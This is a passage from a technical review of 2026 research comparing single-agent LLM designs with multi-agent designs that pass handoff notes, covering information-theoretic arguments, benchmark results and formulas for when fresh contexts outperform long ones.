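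Another failure from that paper would pass any format check. An agent built a database table but forgot to exclude deleted records, and every later analysis reused the table and produced figures that were too high. Errors often spread this way. On software, computer-use and scientific tasks, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that one wrong step makes the next step 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong.

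Votes also go to the same wrong answer more often in such work. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) had models plan workflows and looked at tasks where a wrong plan won the vote although a correct one was among the candidates. With the small model Qwen3.5-9B, two ways of generating plans led to the same wrong winner on 14 of 15 such tasks. With GPT-4o-mini, this happened on only 5 of 22. Many of the wrong plans were well formed but had a subtle mistake in the choice of tool or in how one step depended on another.

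*Odds Law* (2026) proves that when errors have a shared cause, adding votes cannot push the error rate of a majority vote below the share of cases in which a single vote is more likely wrong than right. If a single vote is more likely wrong than right on one step in 10,000, a 100-step task has about a 1% chance of including such a step, and a million-step task is almost certain to include one.

Voting across different models may help, since Pushkin and Abbé found that each model had a mostly different set of hard steps. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) sends each small task to several models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, and groups their answers by meaning before counting votes. It reports 3.4 errors per million on financial documents, customer-support routing and contracts. That is exactly the standard target of the Six Sigma quality method, and measuring a rate that low directly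 would take millions of checked answers, so the figure may rest partly on a voting formula that assumes independent errors.

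## The handoff-note experiments: same subtasks, shared or separate contexts

MAKER's handoff notes for the Towers of Hanoi left nothing out, but notes about a web search or a shopping task usually omit something. To measure the effect of these omissions, researchers have given agents the same work once in a single shared context and once in separate contexts linked by handoff notes.

### Why one agent with the full record should win

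Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, begin with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Write $M$ for an agent's full context, $m$ for a note based on it and $Y$ for the correct answer. The mutual information $I(Y;M)$ measures, in bits, how far the context narrows down the answer, where one bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities. The theorem is

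$$I(Y;M) \ge I(Y;m).$$

In words, a summary can't hold more information about the answer than its source.

Suppose any of four hotels in Santa Fe could be the right one. The dog rules out two, and the hire car, which needs parking, rules out one of the others. The full context includes both facts, which together provide two bits of information and leave one hotel. A note that mentions only the dog provides one bit, so its reader picks the right hotel half the time.

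The same reasoning applies to accuracy. An agent with the full context could write the note itself and decide from it alone, as a reader would, so its best possible error rate is never higher than the reader's. Tran and Kiela conclude that, for the same amount of reasoning, one agent with the whole context should do at least as well as several agents that pass notes.

This holds only for an ideal reader. A model that uses a long context badly is effectively working from a degraded copy, and the theorem does not show whether that copy is better than a good note. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) adds in *PACE* that a theorem about information cannot determine which of two real systems scores higher for the same number of tokens.

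The argument also assumes that the note-writers learn nothing the single agent lacks. *Global Coherence* (2026) proves that agents cannot gain information by exchanging messages, however long, unless one of them makes a new observation. A sub-agent makes one when it opens a web page. A single agent could open the same page, but would then have to keep its text in context for the rest of the task.

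### Equal thinking budgets

Tran and Kiela tested the prediction on multi-hop questions, which require several linked facts, from two benchmarks. They capped the number of thinking tokens, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and compared several designs under the same cap. The single agent got the whole cap in one call. The other designs divided it:

- **Sequential:** a planner splits the question into steps. The agent for each step reads the question, the plan and the short outputs of earlier steps.
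- **Parallel subtasks:** agents work on separate parts without seeing each other's output.
- **Debate:** two agents answer, then criticise each other's answers.

In the first two, a final agent combines the outputs; in a debate, it picks the better answer. The table gives accuracy averaged over the two benchmarks and four models (Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro).

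| Cap on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Parallel subtasks | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 39.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.0% |

A cap of 100 tokens leaves hardly any room to reason. At caps of 500 tokens or more, the single agent had the highest average, and the sequential agents were 1.4 to 4.1 points behind. Debate nearly matched the single agent at the highest caps, but it used more of its allowance. On MuSiQue, the harder benchmark, with a cap of 10,000 tokens, Qwen3 averaged 1,462 thinking tokens as a single agent, 1,811 in sequence and 4,465 in debate.

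The budgets were therefore equal only as upper limits, and the token counts for Gemini are doubtful. With a cap of 10,000 tokens, Google's service reported 1,687 thinking tokens for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the visible reasoning came to about 360. With the Gemini models, debate often beat the single agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with debate on MuSiQue at every cap. At a cap of 5,000, it scored 47.0% with debate and 41.9% as a single agent, though debate used about three times as many reported tokens.

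Comparisons in this literature often involve unequal amounts of computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies. In 123 comparisons, a multi-agent system had beaten a single agent that answered once. In 53 of them, the lead disappeared when the single agent could answer several times and combine its answers.

The sequential agents did worse mainly because they never reached the right answer, not because they reached it and then lost it. On the MuSiQue questions, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and a cap of 1,000, only the single agent was right on 124 questions and only the sequential agents on 72. In 23 of the 124, the sequential agents had written the correct answer in their reasoning but lost it by the end. In the other 101 it never appeared, although a missing intermediate fact may have caused some of those failures. The single agent also lost answers it had written down,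 in 9 of the 72. Tran and Kiela think the sequential agents mostly drifted, since they considered about twice as many people, places and things per question and kept less closely to its wording.

Without a cap, the difference nearly vanished for newer models. On MuSiQue, Gemini 2 Flash scored 34.7% as a single agent and 30.8% in sequence, but the gap was at most 0.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro Preview. Tran and Kiela count this as support for the single agent, but it seems better described as a tie. On questions this short, the notes apparently did not lower a recent model's accuracy.

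### When the single agent's reasoning is corrupted

If separate agents help when a single agent uses its context badly, damaging the context enough should reverse the result. Tran and Kiela tested this with Qwen3-30B on MuSiQue, with a cap of 1,000 thinking tokens. They let the model reason, damaged the reasoning text, and then had the model answer. The table shows accuracy at the heaviest level of each kind of damage.

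| Damage to the reasoning | Single agent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 22.9% |
| 30 irrelevant sentences added | 25.6% | 23.3% |
| 70% of words deleted | 22.9% | 21.5% |
| 70% of words masked | 22.0% | 23.1% |
| 70% of tokens replaced with random ones | 20.0% | 22.5% |

The order reversed in the last two rows, but only by 1.1 and 2.5 points. The single agent was ahead in every condition at 30% damage.

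This is weak evidence about long agent histories. Tran and Kiela damaged only the model's own reasoning and left the question intact, whereas a real history contains clutter from outside. The closest match to such clutter in their tests was irrelevant sentences on topics similar to the question, and the single agent kept its lead when these were added. The random tokens hardly hurt the sequential agents, probably in part because each agent writes a short output after the damage, so the next one starts from clean text. That would be an advantage of notes in dealing with garbled text rather than long text.

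### A trade-off between clutter and lost facts

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, express both sides of the tradeoff in one formula. They first prove that if a handoff note could be as long as the context, agents with separate contexts could exactly reproduce a single agent by passing on everything. Any difference between the two designs must then come from what shorter notes leave out, which may be clutter or useful information.

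Let $X$ be the instructions for the next subtask and $Y$ its correct result. Yu and colleagues give each note a cost, where lower is better:

$$L(m) = I(M;m) - \beta\, I(m;Y \mid X).$$

The first term is how many bits of information the note contains about the old context. The second is how many bits it contains about the next result, beyond what the instructions provide. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of a useful bit relative to the burden of reading one more bit.

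A shared record corresponds to a note that is the whole context, $m = M$. The first term is then $H(M)$, the entropy of the context, which is the total number of bits in it. The gain from using a short note is the cost of the shared record minus the cost of the note:

$$G = L(M) - L(m) = \underbrace{H(M) - I(M;m)}_{H(M\mid m)} - \beta\,\underbrace{\big[I(M;Y\mid X) - I(m;Y\mid X)\big]}_{\Delta}.$$

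So

$$G = H(M \mid m) - \beta\Delta.$$

Here $H(M\mid m)$ is the number of bits in the context that the note's reader no longer has to process, and $\Delta$ is the number of useful bits lost. By the data processing inequality, $\Delta$ is never negative.

For example, suppose the context consists of 20 independent yes-or-no facts, four of which identify the right hotel among sixteen. A note that carries five facts, including those four, removes 15 bits and loses nothing useful, so $G = 15$. A second note also carries five facts but includes only three of the four, so $\Delta = 1$ and $G = 15 - \beta$. The second note is better than the full record when $\beta = 5$ ($G = 10$) and worse when $\beta = 40$ ($G = -25$).

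Yu and colleagues argue that stronger models have a higher $\beta$ because clutter bothers them less, which makes a lost fact relatively more costly. They also expect stronger models to gain less when the note is complete. The formula does not quite deliver this, because with $\Delta = 0$ the gain is 15 for every model. Dividing by $\beta$ helps, since it measures the gain in useful bits:

$$\frac{G}{\beta} = \frac{H(M\mid m)}{\beta} - \Delta.$$

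The complete note then gives the weaker model 3 useful bits and the stronger one 0.375, while each model loses one bit because of the missing fact.

The formula covers a single handoff. In a chain, a note can be complete for the next subtask but omit something a later one needs. If planning the drive to Santa Fe doesn't require knowing about the dog, a note that is complete for that subtask can leave the dog out, and the hotel subtask after it will lack that information. Yu and colleagues show that a locally complete note is safe only when the next subtask's result already reflects everything a later subtask needs from the earlier work.

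### Three designs on five benchmarks

To separate the effect of dividing a task from the effect of isolating its parts, Yu and colleagues compared three designs with the same limit on total steps:

- **Plain single agent:** one record and no planned subtasks.
- **Shared history:** the agent works through planned subtasks in order, with a role for each, and always reads everything that came before.
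- **Separate contexts:** the same subtasks and roles, but each worker reads only its instructions and a handoff note.

The last two use the same prompts and differ only in what the later workers read, so comparing them provides the test that Task-Decoupled Planning lacked. The notes have to do different things on different benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Division of the work | What the note carries |
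|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 134 household tasks in a text game | One worker finds the objects, another uses them | Each object and its location |
| WideSearch | 66 web searches that fill in a table | Three workers each search for part of the table | Nothing |
| WebShop | 100 purchases in a simulated shop | One worker finds candidates, another buys | Products, prices and options |
| WorkBench | 210 office requests | One worker looks things up, another acts | The exact values for the action |
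| TravelPlanner | 180 trips | Transport first, then rooms, meals and attractions, then a final plan | The list of cities |

Yu and colleagues judged that a short note could be complete for ALFWorld, WideSearch and TravelPlanner's commonsense rules. They expected notes to lose something important for WebShop, TravelPlanner's hard constraints such as the budget, and especially WorkBench.

The experiments used a weak model (Qwen2.5-7B), a medium one (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (Qwen3.5-27B), though all three are well below the best current models. The table gives the gain from separate contexts over the shared history in percentage points, with the gain over the plain single agent in brackets. The scores are success rates, except for WideSearch, where F1 measures how many entries the agent got right in the table it had to fill in.

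| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | +19.4 (0.0) | +15.7 (−1.5) | +2.3 (−6.0) |
| WideSearch | +7.9 (+11.4) | +6.3 (+14.1) | +2.8 (+2.6) |
| TravelPlanner, commonsense | +1.1 (+1.1) | +18.3 (+10.0) | +2.8 (+4.4) |
| WebShop | +8.0 (+5.0) | +8.6 (−5.0) | −0.3 (+0.3) |
| WorkBench | −0.5 (−3.4) | −8.6 (−6.2) | −1.4 (−3.4) |
| TravelPlanner, hard constraints | +1.7 (+1.7) | +16.1 (+11.6) | −23.3 (−17.7) |

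Separate contexts did better than the shared history in all nine cases where Yu and colleagues expected a complete note, but did worse than it with every model on WorkBench. On TravelPlanner, the strongest model met all the hard constraints in 88 of 180 plans with the shared history and in 46 with separate contexts. This is the largest effect in the study, and it is too large to attribute to chance.

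Many of the other effects are tiny. On WorkBench, the weakest model's loss is one task out of 210 and the strongest model's is three. The strongest model gains three tasks out of 134 on ALFWorld, and its results on WebShop differ by less than one purchase in a hundred.

The sorting of benchmarks is also a judgement. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they assigned the types by analysing the tasks, without measuring them, and that they used $\beta$ only as a loose stand-in for capability. The theory can therefore explain a gain by saying that clutter mattered more than missing facts, and a loss by saying the reverse, with no independent measurement to check either explanation. It does predict that the gain should fall steadily from the weakest model to the strongest, but this happened in only two of the six rows. On WorkBench and on both halves of TravelPlanner, the medium model stands out.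 The weakest model may be a poor test on TravelPlanner, because it produced almost no valid trips under any design.

### The plan can do more harm than the clutter

The numbers in brackets are less favorable to separate contexts. On ALFWorld, the plain agent did at least as well for every model. The figures above come from runs with worked examples in the prompt, where the strongest model completed 99.3% of the tasks as a plain agent and 93.3% with separate contexts. Without examples, it completed 90.3% and 89.5%, a difference of one task.

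Much of the gain on ALFWorld thus came from recovering performance lost by following the planned subtasks. With worked examples, the weakest model completed 67.9% of the tasks as a plain agent, 48.5% when it followed the subtasks in a shared history, and 67.9% again with separate contexts. Without examples, it did do better with separate contexts than as a plain agent, completing 54.5% of the tasks compared with 36.6%. But adding examples to the plain agent's prompt helped more than separating the contexts did.

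Yu and colleagues also tested the plan alone by giving a single agent the instructions for all the subtasks at once and having it work in one context. On ALFWorld without worked examples, this lowered success by 6.8 points for the weakest model, 5.9 for the middle one and 19.4 for the strongest. On WebShop, the two weaker models lost 5.0 and 8.3 points, and the strongest gained 1.9. They conclude that the benefit of separate contexts comes from isolation, not from dividing the task.

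This conclusion is too broad. These particular plans were often worse than no plan, perhaps because a worker that could look at objects but not touch them had to leave an object where it found it and come back later. The way the instructions were presented also mattered a lot. In a shared history, the strongest model scored 70.9% when given all its instructions at once and 88.8% when given the same subtasks one at a time, a gain of 17.9 points. Separate contexts then added only 0.7 points.

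The results were different on WideSearch, which Yu and colleagues left out of this test. GPT-4o-mini scored 38.7% as a plain agent, 46.5% when it worked through the three parts in a single context, and 52.8% with a separate context for each part. Dividing the work therefore added 7.8 points, and separating the contexts added another 6.3. The subtasks are independent, so no handoff note had to pass information between them.

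### Taking facts out of the notes

Yu and colleagues then removed information from the notes. On ALFWorld they deleted object locations and states, and on WebShop they kept only the product name. If lost facts cause failures, success should fall.

Performance fell, but not by much. On ALFWorld it fell by 1.5 points (two tasks) for each of the two weaker models and by 5.2 points (seven tasks) for the strongest. The larger loss for the strongest model fits the theory. On WebShop the order was reversed, with GPT-4o-mini losing 7.8 points and Qwen3.5-27B losing 1.0.

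The small losses on ALFWorld are surprising, because the note contained little besides the object's location. The second worker could presumably look for the object again. The AppWorld agents that Min and colleagues studied could also recover what a summary had dropped by taking extra steps. Losing a fact that an agent can easily find again makes little difference to the result, however many bits the fact contributes to $\Delta$.

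### Next Friday

In one WorkBench request, the agent should create a task for a colleague called Kofi, due "next Friday", if a website had more than ten visits on any day since 17 September. The simulated date is Thursday, 30 November 2023, and the benchmark counts 8 December as the correct deadline. With the shared history, both GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5-27B created the right task.

With separate contexts, both models failed. GPT-4o-mini's reading worker found the visits and worked out the correct date, but then tried to create the task itself. The program blocked this because only the second worker may write. The reading worker then concluded that nothing could be done and sent a note with the result "no action". Qwen3.5-27B's reading worker took "next Friday" to mean 1 December and put that date in the note, and the second worker copied it.

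Yu and colleagues blame the failure on information lost in the note, because its fields can hold a date but not the phrase "next Friday". But the second worker's standing prompt includes today's date and an instruction to reread the original request, so the worker probably had what it needed to spot the mistake. The same prompt also includes an instruction to trust the values in the note and not check them. With a different instruction, the task might have succeeded without adding information to the note.

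In the travel example, a three-day trip from Oakland to Tucson with a budget of $1,400, Qwen3.5-27B stayed within the budget using the shared history but spent $1,599 with separate contexts. None of the searching workers received the budget, but Yu and colleagues write that they kept it for the final planning step, so it is also unclear why the final plan exceeded it. GPT-4o-mini did better with separate contexts on the same trip, but for an unrelated reason. Its shared-history plan had no accommodation on either night, so it failed before the benchmark checked the cost.

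### A complete note that its reader can't use

The formula assumes that a bit useful to one reader is useful to every reader. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove in *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* that this assumption can fail. On some tasks, a reader with limited abilities makes no errors when given the raw context, but errs almost half the time when given a shorter note that contains all the relevant information.

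In another test, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, had to choose the next target and the right kind of action in several benchmarks. It was given only its own limited view, that view plus the full context, or that view plus a short note from a model that had read the full context. The table shows how often it got both choices right.

| Benchmark | Own view only | Full context | Note from a larger model | Note from the same model |
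|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextBench (finding code) | 63.3% | 29.4% | 77.5% | 56.5% |
| ToolSandbox (using tools that keep state) | 88.9% | 90.3% | 65.3% | 91.7% |
| BFCL (calling functions) | 98.0% | 100% | 75.0% | 91.0% |

On ContextBench, the full context more than halved the small model's accuracy, while a good note raised it by 14 points. This is one of the clearest cases for scoped context, though it involves a small model. On the other two benchmarks, the model already had nearly everything it needed, and the larger model's notes did serious harm. The small model's own notes did less harm or none, so a more capable model does not always write better notes. When Xie and colleagues gave different readers the same note, some identified the correct target but still took the wrong action.

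### Do stronger models gain less?

Yu and colleagues' results and other work suggest that they do. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi cites a study of tool-using agents by Kim and others, in which the benefit of using several agents levelled off once a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks.

Some of this pattern is arithmetic. Suppose an agent completes a share $p$ of its tasks, and that separate contexts rescue a fraction $f$ of its failures and spoil a fraction $b$ of its successes. The change in its success rate is

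$$(1-p)f - pb.$$

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives the same expression for agents that debate. With $f = 30\%$ and $b = 5\%$, an agent that completes 40% of its tasks gains 16 percentage points, and one that completes 90% loses 1.5. The stronger agent does worse because it has fewer failures to fix and more successes to break, even if it is no better than the weaker agent at reading a long context.

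In Yu's ALFWorld runs, the gain from separate contexts fell from 19.4 points for the weakest model to 2.3 for the strongest, but the strongest model had only nine points left to gain. Separate contexts removed 38%, 49% and 26% of the failures that remained with a shared history, from the weakest model to the strongest. By this measure the strongest model still gained less, but the difference is much smaller than in raw points.

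Recent models can do much worse in teams than as single agents. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) compared the two on customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. The team did worse in 12 of 13 combinations of model and company. Gemini 3 Flash lost 25, 55 and 81 points, mostly in runs that ran out of their allowance before finishing. But Qwen3.5-4B, a very small model, lost 71 points on the telecom tasks, so the losses did not simply grow with capability. They reflect coordination overhead as well as missing information.

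*Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite trend, with models that were already better at the task gaining more from working as several agents. Llama-3 8B's success rate as a single agent fell from 80% on two-step questions to zero on four-step questions, while the multi-agent version stayed between 60% and 100%. The two findings are compatible if models of middling ability gain the most, because very weak models cannot do the subtasks even in a clean context and very strong ones hardly need the help. Yu's medium model had the largest gain in three of the six rows.

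### Notes based on earlier notes

The information missing from a note also depends on what its writer had read. For *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) built 56 small text worlds with hidden rules, so every note can be checked against the actual rules. In one world, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps indicate how the agent must set the dials, but nothing on the screen reveals this. A "life" ends when the agent reaches the goal, runs out of moves or breaks a rule. The next life has the same rules but a different starting position, so only the rules are worth passing on.

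The rules of each world fit into 300 characters. A fairly weak model reached the goal in 95.8% of lives when it had such a note from the designer, and in 0.6% without one.

Liu then compared a single agent that played eight lives and kept its whole history with a chain of eight agents. Each agent in the chain played one life and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. All six models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, learned less in the chain. After eight lives, the chain was about as good as the single agent had been after four. Between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from its history was lost in the handoffs.

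Two variants of the chain show where the loss came from. When each new agent received the complete record of all earlier lives, it did as well as the single agent, so changing agents did not itself cause the loss. In the other variant, each agent still played from a 300-character note, but the writer of the note could read the records of all earlier lives instead of only the last note and the latest life. This recovered 70% to 82% of the loss on the worlds where it was largest, at least for the stronger models. The share of a world's rules included in GPT-6.1 Sol's notes rose from 24% to 47%. Most of the loss came from summarising summaries, and a smaller part from the 300-character limit.

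Liu attributes this to rules that become clear only after several lives with different settings. A writer who has seen one life and a short note can't yet work out such a rule, so it writes guesses in the next note, and the observations that would have revealed the rule are lost when the life ends. Telling the writer to include evidence, revise the old note, or keep a list of confirmed and open questions made little difference. A longer note helped because it had room for raw observations.

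The loss did not shrink steadily with capability either. It was absent in worlds that a model understood within two lives and in worlds it never understood, and largest in between. A stronger model therefore loses less on a given world of medium difficulty, but starts to lose on harder ones that it can now partly work out.

In many compaction systems, each new summary builds on the last, as in Liu's ordinary chain and the AppWorld summaries in Min and colleagues' tests. Writing every summary from the full record would avoid most of this loss, but with eight lives of equal length, the writers would read 36 lives' worth of text instead of eight lives' worth plus the short notes. The agents that do the work would still read only the 300 characters.

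## The ledger experiment: when a fresh context is worth a handoff

Handoff notes can lose information, and long contexts can make a model less accurate. The better design depends on which loss is larger for the task. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) expresses both losses in the same unit, measures them on a bookkeeping task, and calculates how long the task must be for separate contexts to have the smaller loss.

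### Two costs in one unit

Their theory treats a task as a chain of $L$ steps that succeeds only if every step does. Let $\varepsilon(c)$ be the chance that a step fails when the model reads $c$ tokens of context. The loss of that step is

$$g(c) = -\ln(1-\varepsilon(c)).$$

Taking the logarithm turns the product of success rates into a sum, so a task with a total loss of $G$ succeeds with probability $e^{-G}$. For small failure rates, the loss nearly equals the failure rate. For example, a step that fails 5% of the time has a loss of 0.051. Mittal's law, $r^H$, is the special case in which every step has the same loss.

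A single agent starts with a task statement of $c_0$ tokens, and each step adds $k$ tokens to its record. At step $t$ it reads $c_0 + kt$ tokens, so its total loss is

$$G_{\text{single}} = \sum_{t=1}^{L} g(c_0 + kt).$$

If $g$ rises with $c$, every step is riskier than the one before. This growing extra loss is the attention cost.

In the alternative design, each agent does $m$ steps and then writes a note of $s$ tokens for a fresh agent. On its $i$-th step, the fresh agent reads $c_0 + s + ki$ tokens, no matter how far the task has progressed. But each handoff adds a loss $h$, which is how much worse an agent does with the note than it would with the full history if the history's length did not hurt performance.

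*When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) had already drawn a similar distinction for long documents split among several model calls. It separates the confusion that grows with length from the errors caused by links between the pieces and by combining the results. Anchan and Sen apply the idea to sequential steps.

### The crossover

The formulas are simplest when the loss rises in a straight line, $g(c) = g_0 + \lambda c$, and each fresh agent does only one step. At step $t$, the single agent then reads $k(t-1) - s$ more tokens than a fresh agent would, which costs it $\lambda$ times that number in extra loss. The fresh agents pay $h$ at every step after the first. Adding up the differences over steps 2 to $L$ gives the advantage of separate contexts:

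$$D(L) = (L-1)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda k L - \lambda s - h\right).$$

The advantage is positive when $L$ is greater than $2(h+\lambda s)/(\lambda k)$, so the shortest task on which separate contexts win has

$$L^* = \left\lfloor \frac{2(h + \lambda s)}{\lambda k} \right\rfloor + 1$$

steps, where the brackets mean rounding down. (The formula assumes at least two steps, since a one-step task has no handoff.)

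Anchan and Sen illustrate this with an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. The numbers are invented but plausible. The task statement has 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds $k = 400$, and a note has $s = 300$. The loss is $0.002 + 5\times10^{-6}c$, and each handoff costs $h = 0.02$, about a 2% chance of ruining the task. A fresh agent then fails about 1% of its steps, while the single agent's failure rate reaches 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the 100th. The crossover is

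$$\frac{2(0.02 + 5\times10^{-6}\times 300)}{5\times10^{-6}\times 400} = \frac{0.043}{0.002} = 21.5, \quad\text{so } L^* = 22.$$

At 22 transactions, the two designs are almost tied, each completing about 52% of ledgers. If the penalty per handoff were 0.05 instead, the crossover would move to 52 transactions.

The crossover comes earlier when each step adds more text or the model handles long contexts poorly, and later when the notes lose more information. For the best current models, $\lambda$ is probably the important number. If the invented slope were ten times smaller and the handoff loss stayed the same, the crossover would come at 202 transactions.

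### How many steps each agent should do

Agents that hand off after every transaction pay the handoff cost too often. With $m$ steps per agent on a long task, each step carries about $\lambda k m/2$ of attention cost and a share $h/m$ of one handoff. The first grows with $m$ and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative of their sum to zero gives $\lambda k/2 = h/m^2$, and hence

$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{2h}{\lambda k}}.$$

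For the invented ledger, this is $\sqrt{0.04/0.002} \approx 4.5$ transactions. The table gives the success rates the formulas imply for a ledger of 100 transactions.

| Transactions per agent | Chance of a perfect ledger |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% |
| 5 | 16.2% |
| 10 | 12.1% |
| 20 | 5.0% |
| 100 (single agent) | 0.002% |

Handing off every 20 transactions is about as bad as handing off after each one, although both are far better than never handing off.

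The crossover also depends on $m$. Anchan and Sen recommend using one agent to reconcile invented ledgers of up to 21 transactions, but this holds only when the alternative is agents that each handle one transaction. By the same numbers, separate contexts do better from the eighth transaction on if each agent handles five.

The note's length involves the same kind of trade-off. A longer note leaves out less but starts the fresh agent further up the curve, so the writer should stop when another token would reduce handoff loss by less than it adds in reading.

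### When the single agent never loses

Suppose that length does no harm, so every step has the same loss $g$. The single agent's total is $Lg$. If $n$ agents share the task, their total is

$$Lg + (n-1)h,$$

which is never smaller. On a flat curve, fresh agents have no attention cost to avoid, and every handoff can only add to the loss. One agent should then do the whole task, however long it is.

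Real curves may also rise for a while and then level off. In one of Anchan and Sen's examples, a one-step agent avoids at most 0.163 of loss and a handoff adds 0.204, so one-step agents don't win at any length. But a two-step agent avoids another 0.147 on its second step and needs only one handoff. Two-step agents first win at 26 steps and win at every length from 28 on. The loss added by a handoff should therefore be compared with all the loss the fresh agent avoids before its own handoff, because comparing it with the gain on the next step alone can give the wrong answer.

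These formulas don't require more than one agent. An agent that clears its own context and continues from its own note incurs the same two penalties, so the theory also covers context folding. Anchan and Sen make the same point about tasks with several independent branches. A single agent that works through the branches in one record incurs a penalty for their combined length, most of which it can avoid by starting each branch with a fresh context.

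Handoff losses also limit long chains, because the success rate cannot exceed $e^{-(L-1)h}$. A million-step run needs an $h$ of about one in a million or less, and MAKER could achieve this because it passed on the complete state of the puzzle.

### A curve that is flat for arithmetic and steep for instructions

Anchan and Sen first used padding to measure how performance changed with context length. They gave gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, 100 word problems that each needed six arithmetic operations. Before each question, they put up to 63,000 tokens of ordinary prose without digits, presented as material from earlier in the session. An instruction before the padding asked the model to end with a line giving its answer in a fixed format. The model worked at its low reasoning setting, with at most 1,024 tokens per response, and tried each problem twice at each length.

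| Context length in tokens | Wrong number | Answer line missing | Either failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 107 | 5.5% | 0% | 5.5% |
| 2,117 | 5.0% | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| 8,023 | 5.5% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| 31,641 | 3.5% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| 63,129 | 6.0% | 25.5% | 29.5% |

The model's arithmetic did not get measurably worse with length, though the data are consistent with a change of up to about four points. But at the longest setting, the model left out the required line in 51 of 200 responses, 47 of which had the right number.

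Whether length hurts this model therefore depends on what counts as a failure. A person reading the responses would see 47 correct answers, but a program that looks for the answer line would find nothing and count all 51 steps as failed. Agents depend on such programs because the surrounding software has to be able to read each action. Mittal's agents also produced unreadable turns, more often in longer runs. One of Anchan and Sen's early graders, which took the last whole number in the response, produced a third curve because it sometimes picked up a remainder.

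The two definitions lead to opposite designs. If only the arithmetic matters, separate contexts don't help at lengths up to 63,000 tokens. If the format matters too, the failure rate stays fairly low up to a bend and then climbs. Anchan and Sen put the bend at about 27,000 tokens, although five lengths are too few to locate it well. With an assumed handoff penalty of 0.02, separate contexts would be worth using from step 103 if each step adds 400 tokens, and from step 20 if each adds 2,000, as a web search might. The square-root rule does not apply to a curve of this shape. Each agent should work until its context approaches the bend, because an earlier handoff avoids almost no loss.

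Repeating the instruction next to the question might flatten the curve without any handoff, since the instruction was 63,000 tokens away from where the model needed it. Anchan and Sen expect this but did not test it. If they are right, part of the benefit that scoped designs show elsewhere may come from restating the task in every new context.

### Reconciling a hundred ledgers

The main experiment used real runs of the ledger task with the same model, again at low reasoning effort. Each account started with a balance of 50,000, and after every transaction the model had to report the new balance. There were six kinds of transaction:

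- **Deposit** and **withdrawal**.
- **Fee:** a percentage of the current balance.
- **Hold:** an amount set aside now.
- **Release:** the return of a held amount, three to twelve transactions later.
- **Reversal:** the undoing of a deposit or withdrawal made three to twelve transactions earlier.

A release or reversal gives only the earlier transaction's identifier, so the model has to find the amount in its history or in a handoff note. Administrative text without digits padded each transaction to about 400 tokens.

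The single agent kept one growing conversation. In the other system, each agent handled five transactions and then wrote a note of up to about 225 words for the next. The prompt told each agent to record the balance, all open holds, and the identifiers and amounts of the last twelve transactions. No reversal reaches back more than twelve transactions, so a note that follows these instructions contains everything later agents can need, even if an amount has to pass through three notes to reach them. This makes the ledger an easy case for handoffs, because agents can still copy something wrongly but do not have to guess what will matter, as they would when writing a note about a web search.

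Like Sinha and colleagues, Anchan and Sen graded each step on whether the balance changed by the right amount, so that one mistake would not make every later step wrong. This did not work for fees because they depend on the balance, so once the balance was wrong, later fees usually were too. Among the five-step agents, whose contexts never grew long, the failure rate on fees rose from 7% in the first ten transactions to 72% after the fiftieth. When the balance before the fee was correct, they failed on 5 of 91 early fees and 3 of 55 late ones. Anchan and Sen therefore left fees out of the curve and the main comparison.

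The table shows how often the single agent's steps failed at various context lengths. The last column also leaves out responses that hit the limit of 512 tokens per step.

| Context length in tokens | All transactions | Without fees | Without fees or cut-off responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2,000 | 2.7% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| 4,000–6,000 | 7.1% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| 8,000–10,000 | 11.2% | 6.6% | 5.9% |
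| 13,000–16,000 | 18.5% | 12.9% | 10.4% |
| 20,000–25,000 | 29.4% | 22.7% | 17.4% |
| 30,000–36,000 | 59.8% | 54.8% | 45.2% |
| 36,000–45,000 | 70.7% | 68.2% | 59.9% |

This curve is far steeper than the one from the padding test, in which the same model still did its arithmetic at 63,000 tokens. The model could ignore the padding, but each step of the ledger task depends on the record, which is full of similar transactions with similar identifiers. Anchan and Sen used different software to run the model in the two tests, so the exact figures are not comparable, but the software is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

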